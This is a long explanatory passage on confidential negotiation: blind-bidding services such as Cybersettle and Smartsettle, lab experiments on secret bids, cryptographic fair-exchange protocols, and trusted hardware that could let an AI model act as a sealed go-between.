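Most of what is publicly known about Cybersettle's results comes from the company. In Claims Journal (2003), it put the settlements reached through its system at about half a billion dollars. Claims Journal (2004) carried its announcement that it had processed 100,000 transactions, and reported that lawyers responded to almost half of the offers that the other side had started online. Neither of the 2004 figures is a settlement rate, but if more than half of the offers went unanswered, fewer than half can have ended in a settlement. Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders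 to find out more, and Gabuthy and Marchand give this as a reason for running laboratory experiments.

Public bodies also used Cybersettle. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that a state bureau handling claims against insurers under state control would use it, and that New York City's Comptroller was trying it on claims against the city. The law blog Indisputably later called the city Cybersettle's main client. A profile by the IT History Society describes Cybersettle as handling payments as well as settlements for insurance, healthcare and the public sector.

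### Smartsettle and E v D

Cybersettle's users saw none of each other's bids. Smartsettle ONE, a rival service for disputes over a single number, mixes secret bids with visible ones. Each party places one flag on a slider to show its public position and another to secretly mark a figure it would accept. A claimant can publicly demand £1,900 and secretly mark £1,400, and the £1,400 matters only if it meets the other side's secret figure.

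The visible flags let each side show some movement, which may persuade the other that the negotiation is worth continuing. But a party can also study its opponent's public moves and guess where the opponent will stop, which brings back some of the guesswork that sealed bidding removes.

In February 2019 this kind of software helped settle E v D, a small claim in England. infolaw's *Smart settlement* describes it as a teacher's lawsuit over unpaid fees for a training course. Law Gazette covered what appears to be the same case without naming it. The dispute, over an estimated £2,000, had been in the court's online process for three months, and telephone mediation had failed. The mediator, Graham Ross, said the parties settled within an hour of first using Smartsettle ONE. He called the case the first dispute in a public court in England and Wales to be settled by a computer algorithm.

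The case is interesting because the same two parties had already tried telephone mediation with a human go-between, and it had failed. But it is a single case, reported by the person who introduced the software. Three months of court process may also have tired the parties out, so another telephone mediation might have worked just as well by then.

### Secret bids that can change

Miller and Gertner would let the parties try again only at a later stage of the lawsuit, once they had learned more about the case. The commercial services let users try again immediately, and a laboratory experiment suggests why that might help. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, designed a trading mechanism to reduce the disclosure risk of bidding high. Buyers and sellers never see each other's bids, even after a sale. If the buyer offers more than the seller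 asks, the buyer pays what it bid, the seller receives what it asked, and the computer keeps the difference.

In their example, an item costs the seller 5 and is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller asks for 6 and the buyer offers 8, so the sale goes ahead. The seller gains 1, the buyer gains 2, and the computer keeps 2. Because the computer doesn't set the price at the midpoint of the two bids, neither side can work out the other's bid from the price.

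The experiment took place in Paris in 2019, with 22 groups of six people playing eight games each. Every game offered ten possible trades, some of which let other players contribute. In one version, players made a single sealed bid on each trade. In the other three, they could keep revising their bids, seeing only whether the trade would currently go through. Players completed 27% of the profitable trades with single bids and at least 60% with revisions.

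Most players started low and raised their bids one unit at a time until a trade formed. The previous section showed that this kind of gradual search can uncover an opponent's limit, but here it did more good than harm. Buyers held out for an average profit margin of 70%, compared with 33% for sellers, and took nearly all of the extra gains. Comola and Fafchamps suggest this is because people have had more practice at buying.

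The computer kept the gap between the bids, but its share of the value stayed low because players could trim their bids after a trade had formed. Allowing this weakens the secrecy somewhat, since a buyer can find out what the seller is asking by lowering a bid one unit at a time until the trade disappears.

The bids were secret in all four versions, so the experiment shows the value of being able to revise a secret bid, but it doesn't show that secret bargaining beats open bargaining. For a rough comparison, Comola and Fafchamps cite studies of real markets in which 17–24% of potentially profitable negotiations over used cars and 37% of those on eBay failed. Under covert bargaining in the experiment, up to 40% failed, though trading small numbers of points with strangers in a laboratory is very different from selling a car.

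### A trial of four online procedures

A larger experiment includes the comparison with open bargaining. Hakimov and three co-investigators registered it in June 2026 (Hakimov 2026, *Online Dispute Resolution*). Two people divide 100 points, each worth £0.02. If they don't agree, each receives a private fallback drawn at random between 0 and 100. The plan assigned 800 people to each of four procedures, for four rounds with new pairings each round.

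In the first procedure, the pair bargain directly, making and accepting offers that both can see. In the other three, each person sends the platform a request. If the requests add up to 100 or less, the platform recommends giving each person their request plus half of what is left over. Either person can reject the recommendation. The three procedures differ in what happens when the requests add up to more than 100.

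| Procedure | Requests of 40 and 50 | Requests of 60 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| One request each | Recommends 45 and 55 | Recommends no deal |
| One chance to revise | Recommends 45 and 55 | Both may send a new request |
| Algorithmic compromise | Recommends 45 and 55 | Estimates the fallbacks behind the requests; if these are 45 and 40, recommends 52.5 and 47.5 |

The algorithm learns how people's requests relate to their fallbacks from the group whose members made one request each. In July the researchers added a fifth group of 600 people. The algorithm for this group corrects the requests by 50% more, so it finds room for a compromise more often.

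The registry entry, last updated on July 8, 2026, reports no agreement rates or earnings. According to the entry, the researchers dropped a planned extra run because people facing the algorithm had not made significantly different requests from people who got only one try. This seems to conflict with Gabuthy and Marchand's finding that help with near misses makes bidders greedier. The reason could be that Gabuthy and Marchand's margin was a fixed rule that produced a final price, while this algorithm only makes a recommendation that either side can turn down.

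When the trial's results arrive, the most useful comparison will be between direct bargaining and a single sealed request, with payoffs counted only for pairs who could have gained from a deal. The trial is large enough to detect a difference of about 8 or 9 percentage points in how often these pairs fail to agree. It won't test binding bids like those Cybersettle used.

### What users have to take on trust

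Mediators, clerks and companies all see both sides' secrets. A mediator who has heard one side say yes may unintentionally reveal it by sounding more hopeful with the other. Cybersettle's insurers entered all three offers before the claimant had bid, so for days or weeks the company held a list of what each insurer was prepared to pay. A single employee could have defeated the system by passing that list to a claimant's lawyer. Users also had to take the company's word that it deleted failed bids.

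Go-betweens also have their own interests. A mediator who wants a reputation for settling cases may prefer any deal to none, and may choose the figure that the more stubborn side will accept. Insurers and cities bring a blind-bidding company thousands of claims, while many claimants bring only one. Under Cybersettle's patent, the insurer could propose the settlement margin and the price formula, and the claimant's side had to accept them to take part. An operator that keeps the gap between two bids as payment, as the computer did in Comola and Fafchamps's experiment, would earn more if the parties never discovered how large the gap was. Users must place even more trust in software that does more than compare two numbers. Law Gazette describes Smartsettle's algorithms as learning each side's bidding tactics and nudging the parties towards a settlement, and a user cannot easily tell whether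 both sides are being nudged equally.

Dishonest comparison of the bids is the hardest abuse to catch. Under Cybersettle's patent, authorised administrators can review, change and delete cases. Suppose a payer bids £12,000, a claimant bids £10,000, and an operator who favours the claimant announces £11,500 instead of the true midpoint of £11,000. The payer doubles the announced price, subtracts its own bid and concludes that the claimant asked for £11,000. The claimant does the same and concludes that the payer offered £13,000. Both conclusions are believable, and the price is within the limits each side accepted. A false report of "no deal" would be just as convincing. The payer and the claimant could discover either lie only by showing each other their bids.

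## Replacing the go-between with cryptography

A dishonest operator can invent a price because it alone sees both bids. If the payer and the claimant could compare their bids without handing them to anyone, nobody could misreport the result, sell the bids or favour a regular customer. Cryptography makes this possible, though the simplest tool is too weak.

### Sealed commitments

A sealed commitment fixes a choice now and hides it until later. To seal the word "yes", A's computer attaches a long random number to it and runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. A sends B the fingerprint, and B can't recover the word from it. Without the random number, B could fingerprint "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

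To open the seal, A sends the word and the random number, and B recomputes the fingerprint. A can't switch to "no" in the meantime, because finding another random number that gives "no" the same fingerprint would take any computer far too long.

In the dispute over 100, A and B could each seal a yes or no to an even split, exchange fingerprints of the sealed answers, and then open the answers. Neither could adapt its answer to the other's. But if A sealed a yes and B a no, opening the answers would show B that A would have accepted 50, leaving A no better off than if it had offered 50 openly.

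One side also has to open its sealed answer first. If A does, B sees A's yes and can stop replying, perhaps blaming a broken connection. The seal keeps B from changing its answer but can't make B reveal it. Even if B sealed a yes, it may now prefer to hold out for 75.

### Imitating an honest go-between

Secure multi-party computation lets the parties work out the announcement without showing each other their answers. Cryptographers judge such a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary, perfectly honest go-between. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) calls a protocol secure if a cheating party can achieve nothing through it that they couldn't achieve through the honest go-between.

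Suppose B answers no. The honest go-between would tell B only "no deal", which B could have predicted. The protocol keeps A's answer private if B, knowing only its own answer and that result, could write a fake record of the whole exchange that no practical computer program could distinguish from the real one. The real record then can't reveal A's answer, because B could have made up an equivalent one without knowing that answer.

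A secure protocol must match an honest go-between in more than privacy. The go-between announces the true result, so B must not be able to make A believe a false one. It also collects both answers before announcing anything, so B must not be able to base its answer on A's. But B could say yes to an honest go-between without meaning it, so a protocol that allows this still counts as secure.

### Computing AND with two locked boxes

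A and B can use oblivious transfer to compute AND, the function that gives "deal" only if both say yes. In oblivious transfer, one party offers two messages and the other reads exactly one, without the sender learning which.

1. B sends A two open padlocks, marked "yes" and "no". B has a key only to the one that matches its own answer, and A can't tell which one that is.
2. A puts a slip of paper in each of two boxes, locks one with each padlock and sends both to B. The slip in the "no" box always reads "no deal". The slip in the "yes" box reads "deal" if A's answer is yes, and "no deal" if it is no.
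3. B opens the box it has a key to, reads the slip and tells A what it says.

If B said no, B finds a slip reading "no deal" whatever A answered, and A's answer stays locked in the other box. If B said yes, the slip shows A's answer, which an honest go-between's announcement would also have revealed. A sees only two padlocks and the result.

In software, the padlocks are numbers. Suppose A and B do all their arithmetic by keeping the remainder after dividing by 23, and both know the numbers 2 and 12. B wants to say yes, so it picks a secret key, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16, which becomes the "yes" padlock. The two padlocks must multiply to 12, so the "no" padlock is 18 (16 × 18 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12). This rule prevents B from having both keys, because adding them would reveal which power of 2 gives 12, and the method assumes that nobody can work that out.

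Let 3 stand for "deal" and 4 for "no deal". To lock "deal" in the "yes" box, A picks a random number, in this case also 3, and computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2. A multiplies the message by this remainder to get 6, and sends B the 6 together with 2³ = 8. B raises 8 to the power of its key, 4, which also gives 4,096 and so the same remainder of 2. B then divides 6 by 2 to get 3, which means "deal".

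To open the "no" box, B would need to know which power of 2 gives 18. With numbers this small, anyone can find it by trial (it is 6), but real systems can use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which cryptographers assume the search is infeasible. If B had wanted to say no, it would have swapped the two labels. A would still have seen two numbers that multiply to 12 and could not have told which one had a key.

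This simple version relies on both parties following the steps. For instance, A could put "deal" in both boxes, and B would then read "deal" after saying no. Stronger versions require each party to prove, without revealing its answer, that it followed the rules. Such proofs can also stop B from misreporting the slip, but they can't force B to report it.

### Quitting with the result

If both said yes, B reads "deal", learns that A will take 50, and can disconnect before telling A. This is worse for A than the false yes described earlier, where A could use the go-between's announcement to hold B to the deal. Without an announcement, A can't enforce the deal or claim a deposit that B forfeits only for backing out of a deal.

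Asharov, Beimel and colleagues (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, use the term "security with abort" for a guarantee that the inputs stay private and the result is correct, though a cheater may get the result and deny it to the other party. Complete fairness is a stronger guarantee, under which if one party gets the result, the other does too.

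Reversing the roles would only let A quit instead. Gordon and colleagues describe an older approach, gradual release, in which the parties reveal the result so slowly that both would need a similar amount of extra computing to work out the rest alone. It works for any function but gives only partial fairness, and a party with much faster computers could still finish first. Under Bentov and Kumaresan's Bitcoin scheme, a party can still quit but pays a penalty if it does.

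### Cleve's coin toss

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties can't have complete fairness for every function. The proof concerns two computers tossing a coin over a network.

A and B might try to toss a coin using a sealed commitment. B seals a random bit, 0 or 1, A announces a random bit, and B opens the seal. The toss is heads if the bits differ and tails if they match. But B knows the outcome before opening the seal. If B wants heads, it can refuse to open whenever the result is tails, and A then has to toss a coin alone. This gives B heads three times out of four. Repeating the procedure many times and taking the majority result shrinks this advantage, because one refusal can shift the count by only one.

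Cleve showed that in any r-round protocol in which honest parties always agree on the outcome, one party can push the other's outcome away from 50–50 by at least 1/(8r + 2), so no such protocol removes this bias entirely. With 100 rounds, the minimum bias is about 0.12 percentage points. Getting it below one in a million takes at least about 125,000 rounds.

To see why, suppose each party keeps a note of the outcome it would declare if the other stopped replying now. Before any messages, the two notes are independent and match only by chance. By the end they always match, so at some point one party's note must start to match the other's more often than chance. A cheater can follow the protocol honestly up to that point, then stop either at once or one round later, depending on the outcome in its own note. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple cheaters like this and shows that their average effect is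 at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them has an effect that large. Better cryptography doesn't help, because these cheaters don't break any codes.

The rule "heads if the bits differ" is the function XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Cleve's theorem rules out computing XOR with complete fairness, because two parties who could do so could toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit.

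For about twenty years, cryptographers took the theorem to mean that two parties could compute nothing interesting with complete fairness. Asharov (2014), in *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, gives the intuition behind this belief. The parties start out knowing nothing about the result and end up knowing all of it. Because they can't send messages simultaneously, at some point one of them must know more about the result than the other, and can quit then.

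### AND in four messages

Gordon and colleagues disproved this belief. They found completely fair protocols for AND, for comparing two numbers, and more generally for any yes/no function with a manageable number of possible inputs and no "embedded XOR".

A function has an embedded XOR if there are two inputs for A and two for B such that either party changes the result by switching between its two, whichever input the other has chosen.

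| A's input | B's input | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

AND has no embedded XOR. Under XOR, changing either party's input always changes the result, but under AND, if B enters 0, the result is 0 whatever A enters. Each party has only two possible inputs, so there is no other combination to check.

Gordon and colleagues' protocol begins with an ordinary secure computation that offers only security with abort. The computation prepares two hidden slots for each party, one containing the result and the other blank. It splits the contents of every slot into two random-looking halves and gives one half to each party. Neither party can learn anything from its own halves, so neither gains by quitting at this stage.

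A finds its result in slot 1 if A said no and in slot 2 if A said yes; for B the slots are reversed. The parties then take turns sending each other the missing halves, with tags that expose any tampering.

| Message | What the recipient reads |
|---|---|
| 1. B sends the missing half of A's slot 1 | "No deal" if A said no, otherwise a blank |
| 2. A sends the missing half of B's slot 1 | The result if B said yes, otherwise a blank |
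| 3. B sends the missing half of A's slot 2 | The result if A said yes, otherwise a blank |
| 4. A sends the missing half of B's slot 2 | "No deal" if B said no, otherwise a blank |

Suppose both said yes. After message 2, B knows there is a deal but A doesn't. If B quits now, A's software treats B's answer as yes and correctly reports a deal. B can therefore no longer learn that A would accept 50 without A learning that B would too.

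If B had said no and quit at the same point, A's software would report a deal that B didn't want. B would have gained nothing, because B would have read only a blank. An honest go-between would have announced the same result if B had said yes.

A can't exploit the order either. If A quits before message 2, B's software treats that as a no, and even if A said yes, A has read only a blank by then. After message 3, A knows the result, but so does B. If B said yes, it read the result in message 2, and if B said no, it already knew there would be no deal.

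In the published protocol, A's software treats B's answer as yes even if B drops out before message 1. A practical version could treat it as no at that stage, since neither party has learned anything about the other. This would avoid announcing a deal when B's internet connection has failed.

### Comparing two figures

Comparing a payer's maximum with a claimant's minimum also passes the test, because the comparison contains no embedded XOR. Raising the payer's maximum can create a deal but never destroy one, whatever the claimant's minimum is. In an embedded XOR, the same increase would have to create a deal with one claimant and destroy a deal with another.

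The comparison protocol gives each party one slot for every figure it might enter. In each round, the parties open one of the payer's slots and then one of the claimant's, working from the lowest figure to the highest. Suppose the payer can enter £0, £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000, and the claimant £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 or £40,000. The payer reads the result in round 1 if it entered £0 and in round 4 if it entered £30,000. The claimant reads it in round 1 if it entered £10,000 and in round 4 if it entered £40,000.

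If the payer enters £30,000 and the claimant £10,000, the claimant sees "deal" in round 1, three rounds before the payer does. If the claimant quits in round 3, the payer's software uses the previous round's figure, £20,000, as the claimant's minimum and also reports a deal. If the payer enters £10,000 and the claimant £30,000, the payer sees "no deal" in round 2. If the payer quits in round 3, the claimant's software uses £20,000 as the payer's maximum and reports no deal.

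This works for every pair of figures. When there is a deal, the claimant always learns of it before the payer, and if the claimant quits, the payer's software treats that as acceptance. When there is no deal, the payer always learns first, and if the payer quits, the claimant's software treats that as refusal. Quitting after reading the result therefore never leaves the two sides with different results.

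The protocol needs one round for each possible figure. If a round takes 50 milliseconds, covering bids up to £100,000 takes about five seconds in steps of £1,000, 83 minutes in steps of £1, and nearly six days in steps of a penny.

### Choosing from a list

A and B might draw up three packages instead of voting on one proposal. Each secretly picks a package, and they settle if the picks match. The function that checks for a match does have an embedded XOR, because if B has picked package 1 or 2, A always changes the result by switching between those two.

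An embedded XOR doesn't always rule out complete fairness. Gordon and colleagues found a different protocol that achieves it for some functions with an embedded XOR. In every round, each party sees a provisional result. Until a secret, randomly chosen round, the computation produces fake results by making up an answer for the other side. From that round on, the results are real. A party that quits after seeing "deal" can't be sure the result was real.

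Asharov and colleagues later modified this protocol and worked out exactly which yes/no functions two parties can compute with complete fairness when both receive the same result. Their test uses a table of the function's results, with a row for each of A's inputs, a column for each of B's, and 1 for a deal. A function qualifies if some weighted sum of the rows, or of the columns, is all 0s or all 1s. The weights may be negative but must add up to 1.

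With three packages, each row contains a single 1 in a different column, so the weighted sum of the rows is the list of weights. The weights must therefore add up to 0 to give all 0s, or to 3 to give all 1s. The same is true of the columns, so the function fails.

Letting A also pick "none of these" fixes this by adding a row of 0s to the table. Giving that row a weight of 1 and the others 0 produces all 0s, so the function passes. In general, any agreement-only protocol with a yes/no result and a limited set of inputs passes if at least one party can enter an answer that guarantees no deal. Parties will usually want that option anyway.

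### Adding a price

Gordon and colleagues' guarantee does not cover settlement escrows and blind bidding, because these announce a price as well as whether there is a deal. Cleve's theorem rules out complete fairness for the midpoint rule.

A completely fair midpoint protocol can't exist, because two parties could use it to toss a coin with complete fairness, which is impossible. The payer would toss a private coin and bid £12,000 for heads or £13,000 for tails, while the claimant did the same with £10,000 and £11,000. All four combinations settle, and each side can work out the other's bid from the midpoint. The joint result would be heads if their private tosses matched and tails if they didn't. If either party entered any other figure, the other could tell from the price or the failure to settle, and could toss a coin alone instead. Asharov, Lindell and Rabin (2013), in *Full Characterization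 of Functions that Imply Fair Coin Tossing*, worked out which yes/no functions allow a fair coin toss in this way.

Other pricing rules are less clear-cut. Asharov found completely fair protocols for many functions with more than two possible results, but the general criterion applies only when one party has far more possible inputs than the other. If each side can choose from ten figures and the price is the payer's bid, there are 11 possible results, including "no deal". The criterion would then require one side to have more than 100 possible inputs when the other has ten. Daza and Makriyannis (2017), in *Designing Fully Secure Protocols for Secure Two-Party Computation of Constant-Domain Functions*, offer a more general way to build fair protocols. However, it remained unknown exactly which functions allow one, even for yes/no results, when the two parties receive different results.

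The parties can avoid the problem by fixing the price before they answer, which turns the computation back into AND. They could also seal their bids, run the fair comparison on them, and open them only if there is a deal. The party that opens second can still refuse after seeing the other's exact bid, but by then both know that a deal exists and who is blocking it, so a deposit can deter refusal.

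Adding a third computer also helps. Gordon and colleagues note that protocols can compute any function, including a midpoint, with complete fairness when most participants are honest. The payer, the claimant and one outside computer would be enough if at most one of them cheats. The outside computer wouldn't see either bid, but its operator could still help one side cheat the other.

### A hidden search for a package

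So far the parties have only had to compare answers, but someone also has to draft the package. A human mediator does this by listening to each side in private. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, tested whether a group of software agents could search for a package without revealing their preferences.

In their model, an agreement is a package of items chosen from a list, and each item uses up part of a shared budget. Every agent privately assigns a value to each item, and the aim is to find a package with a high total value. The search starts with a random package and repeatedly adds or removes one item. It keeps the change if the total rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the total to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

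The agents hide their values with secret sharing, which splits a number into parts that reveal nothing on their own. Sakuma and colleagues give an example that uses remainders after dividing by 13. One agent splits 7 into 9 and 11, which add up to 20 and leave 7, and another splits 5 into 4 and 1. One server receives the 9 and the 4 and adds them to get 13, which leaves 0. The other receives the 11 and the 1 and adds them to get 12. The two results add up to 12, the sum of 7 and 5, though neither server has seen either number. Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers are also possible but take many more messages.

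An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein concealed the agents' values but let everyone see each package the search tried. Anyone watching could guess at preferences from which changes the search kept, much as Rani's models estimated a budget from a series of offers. The protocol by Sakuma and colleagues hid the packages, their values and the decisions to keep or reject them, and revealed only the final package and its total value.

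They ran both versions with 2 to 17 agents and at most 100 search steps. With 17 agents, the extra secrecy was expensive.

| | Packages visible during the search | Only the final package and total visible |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 677 seconds | 10,659 seconds |
| Data exchanged | 71 GB | About 2.3 TB |

Three hours may be acceptable for a negotiation that would otherwise take weeks, but that time excludes network delays because all the programs ran on one laptop. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would alone take about five hours. With 16 agents, 70% of the measured time went to generating hidden random numbers, which has little to do with bargaining. Roy and Singh's check of whether a single price is feasible takes a fraction of a second, so it is the secret search that takes so long. A trusted execution environment could run the same search without the cryptographic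 overhead.

The method would need changes before it could serve as an agreement-only protocol. It always produces a package without checking that every agent prefers it to no deal, so the agents would still have to vote on the outcome. With only two agents, publishing the total is also a mistake, because each can subtract its own value to learn the other's.

The design still depends on trust. Three mediators run the search, and two of them hold the shares. If those two combine their shares, they can recover every agent's values. Splitting the shares is safer than giving everything to one company, provided the two mediators are independent.

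### False answers and broken promises

Even a perfect protocol works with whatever the parties enter, including a false yes or an inflated minimum. Asharov points out that completely fair protocols depend on the parties' freedom to choose what they enter. A cheater can always influence the other party's result a little by quitting early, and the proofs show only that the cheater could have had the same influence by giving an honest go-between a different answer, sincere or not.

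Complete fairness also doesn't make anyone carry out the deal. It ensures A and B both know the result, but if A's software reports a deal because B went silent, A has no signature to take to court. The parties could feed signed contracts into the computation and have it release both signatures if they agree, but the guarantee for AND wouldn't cover this because the output would be a long string of data instead of a yes or no. They could instead sign a contract beforehand that makes the result binding, but a court would have to decide whose record of the computation to believe.

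The parties can still draw the same conclusions from a "no deal", or from repeated comparisons, as they could with an honest go-between, but the cryptographic standard does not count these inferences as leaks.

### If the cryptography fails

Gordon and colleagues note that two parties can't compute AND while keeping both answers private against unlimited computing power, so at least one party's secret must depend on a mathematical problem staying hard. In the locked-box protocol, that party is A. B's answer is safe forever, because the padlocks look the same to A either way. But B can keep a copy of the box containing A's answer, and if somebody later finds a way to open it, B will learn whether A would have taken 50. That may not matter once the dispute is over, unless the two still negotiate with each other, as an insurer and a law firm often do.

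This risk has recently become harder to dismiss. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which reports that each company, while testing its unreleased models, discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. According to the statement, they aren't an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because those use different mathematics, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

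The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, so people who use a negotiation protocol can't tell from the statement whether theirs is vulnerable. The padlocks in the example above rely on an older kind of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break in any case. Designers can instead build oblivious transfer on the newer kind of mathematics, which is the sensible choice for offers that must stay secret for years.

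Newer schemes can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any systems in use.

Parties who don't want to rely on a hard mathematical problem can split the computation among three computers and trust that no two of the operators will collude. Each computer's shares of the data then reveal nothing on their own, however much computing power its operator has later. The parties still need secure lines to the computers, because an eavesdropper who recorded all the shares could combine them to recover the data.

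## Secure hardware and AI models as the go-between

The protocols so far compare positions that fit a fixed form, such as a yes, a figure or a choice from a list, but positions written in ordinary language often don't. In a pay dispute, the union might secretly be willing to accept a smaller rise "in return for real protection against outsourcing", while the company would secretly promise "no outsourcing of core work for three years". Whether these positions are compatible depends on what the two sides mean by "real protection" and "core work". Nobody can write a formula in advance that decides compatibility for every phrase they might use.

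An AI model can read both statements, work out whether they can be reconciled, and draft a clause that suits both sides, but it needs the text in unencrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing on encrypted data were not yet practical for AI models at the scale and speed required. A trusted execution environment lets the model process the unencrypted text on a machine without the machine's owner being able to read it.

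### Checking a sealed machine

Suppose A and B rent a server from a cloud company to run an AI model as their go-between. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the chipmaker AMD protects such a program. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that the cloud company can't access. The company can pause the program, switch it off or copy its memory, but it can't read the copy.

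A and B also need to know that the server is running the program they agreed on, not a version that forwards their offers to someone else. They can check this through attestation, in which the server's chip signs a report on what it is running.

1. A and B agree on the whole program, including the AI model, its instructions and the rules for what it may announce. Each computes the program's fingerprint with a hash function, as in a sealed commitment.
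2. When the server loads the program, a separate security processor on the chip computes the fingerprint too and signs a report containing it. The signing key comes from fuses that AMD set when it made the chip.
3. A's software checks the signature against AMD's certificates, and the fingerprint against the one A approved. B's software does the same.
4. Each party sets up a fresh encryption key with the program and uses it to send its position.

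In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) used attestation and a fresh key exchange to protect a user's chat with a language model running on an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Large models usually run on such chips, separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both chips and the connection between them.

Asad and colleagues stress that attestation proves which program the chip loaded, not that the program is correct. The chip will sign an accurate report even if the program contains a back door, so someone working for each side still has to inspect the program before approving its fingerprint.

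If the positions are incompatible, the program outputs "no deal" and shuts down. Once the memory key is gone, any copies the cloud company kept are useless. If the positions are compatible, the program releases all the terms at once, so neither side can read part of the other's concession and then walk away.

However, the hardware doesn't guarantee that both sides receive the result. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's design can't stop the machine's operator from switching the program off. A dishonest operator could also deliver the result to A and block B's copy, which would violate complete fairness. One remedy is for the program to post a single message on a public site, encrypted so that both A and B can read it. The operator can still block the message, but then neither side gets it.

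### An inventor's secret

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to the inventor described earlier, who must show an idea to an investor to get paid for it. It gives the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who invented a clock for finding longitude at sea and then spent decades trying to collect the full reward. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the problem to human memory, since a buyer who inspects an idea and decides against it can't then forget it.

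Cryptography would let the inventor prove individual facts about the idea while hiding the rest, but the investor has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns only that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel. The buyer assumes it is a forklift, pays, and receives an elephant. A single fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival weapons programmes.

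Their solution is to let the investor's AI agent see everything and then make it forget if there is no deal. The negotiation has five steps:

1. The inventor learns how valuable the idea is. The investor doesn't know.
2. Both decide whether to send AI agents into the trusted execution environment. If either refuses, the inventor discloses nothing.
3. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
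4. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. Each agent then accepts or leaves.
5. If both accept, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the payment. If either leaves, or time runs out, the program deletes the session.

The price depends on what the inventor could earn without the investor. Let a be the fraction of the idea's value that the inventor could realise alone. An idea worth V with investment is then worth aV without it, so a deal creates a gain of V − aV. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split this gain equally. The inventor receives

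aV + (V − aV)/2 = V × (1 + a)/2

so the inventor's share is (1 + a)/2. If an idea is worth $10 million and a is 0.4, the inventor could make $4 million alone. The deal creates another $6 million, and the inventor ends up with $7 million and the investor with $3 million.

The arrangement can still work when an agent makes fairly large errors. Stephenson and colleagues let the investor's agent make random errors in the price. When it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, and the pair lose half of their deals this way. When it offers too much, the budget limits the investor's loss. With the inventor's share at 60%, the investor still gains on average as long as the errors stay below 60% of the value of the best possible idea. Without a budget, the limit is 40%. These random errors average out to zero, but a skilled opponent might be able to provoke errors in its own favour.

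### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Whoever runs the hardware may be tempted to break into it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the encrypted idea among several hardware providers, so that at least k of them must work together to reconstruct it. They derive the limit on the idea's value by comparing what k colluding providers could gain with what they could lose.

Let p be the chance that somebody detects any one provider's break-in, and let C be the penalty each colluder pays if anyone detects the plot. If the detections are independent, all k break-ins go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k. The colluders then share the idea's value, V, and get V/k each. With probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, somebody notices at least one break-in, and each colluder loses C. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

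(1 − p)^k × V/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C

which rearranges to

V ≤ k × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k × C

For three colluders and a detection chance of 0.3 each, all three escape notice with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The limit is 3 × 0.657/0.343 × C, or about 5.7C. (The inequality in the paper's main text uses p^k as the chance of detection, but that is the chance of detecting every break-in. Its final formula and appendix use the chance of detecting at least one.)

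| Providers needed to rebuild the secret | Chance of detecting at least one break-in | Most valuable secret that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.43C |
| 2 | 51% | 2.1C |
| 3 | 66% | 5.7C |
| 5 | 83% | 25C |

Stephenson and colleagues' own estimate is much more cautious. They consider five cloud companies, any three of which could rebuild the secret, with a basic detection chance of only 0.5% each. They assume that larger conspiracies are easier to detect, which raises the chance of catching three colluders to 4.4% and gives a limit of 0.138C. They set C at $7.5 billion, roughly the value of each company's business in this kind of hardware, and assume that a detected breach would destroy all of it. Under these assumptions, a secret worth up to about $1 billion is safe. If larger conspiracies are no easier to detect, the limit falls to about $340 million. An inventor with a more valuable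 idea can still disclose part of it.

Even the lower limit is far above the stakes in most negotiations, but the formula leaves out two risks. Providers who break in for one secret could take thousands of others at once and incur the penalty only once, so V should include every secret they could take. The penalty also deters only companies with a business to lose, and if all the providers use the same chips, an outsider who finds a single flaw could get into all of them.

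### Breaking into the hardware

Recent attacks suggest that break-ins can be hard to detect. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that someone with brief access to a server can install a small, cheap device that undermines the protection on Intel and AMD chips. On Intel chips in their default mode, they could read a protected program's memory without stopping the program or changing its attestation. They could also make their own program pass attestation as a trusted one.

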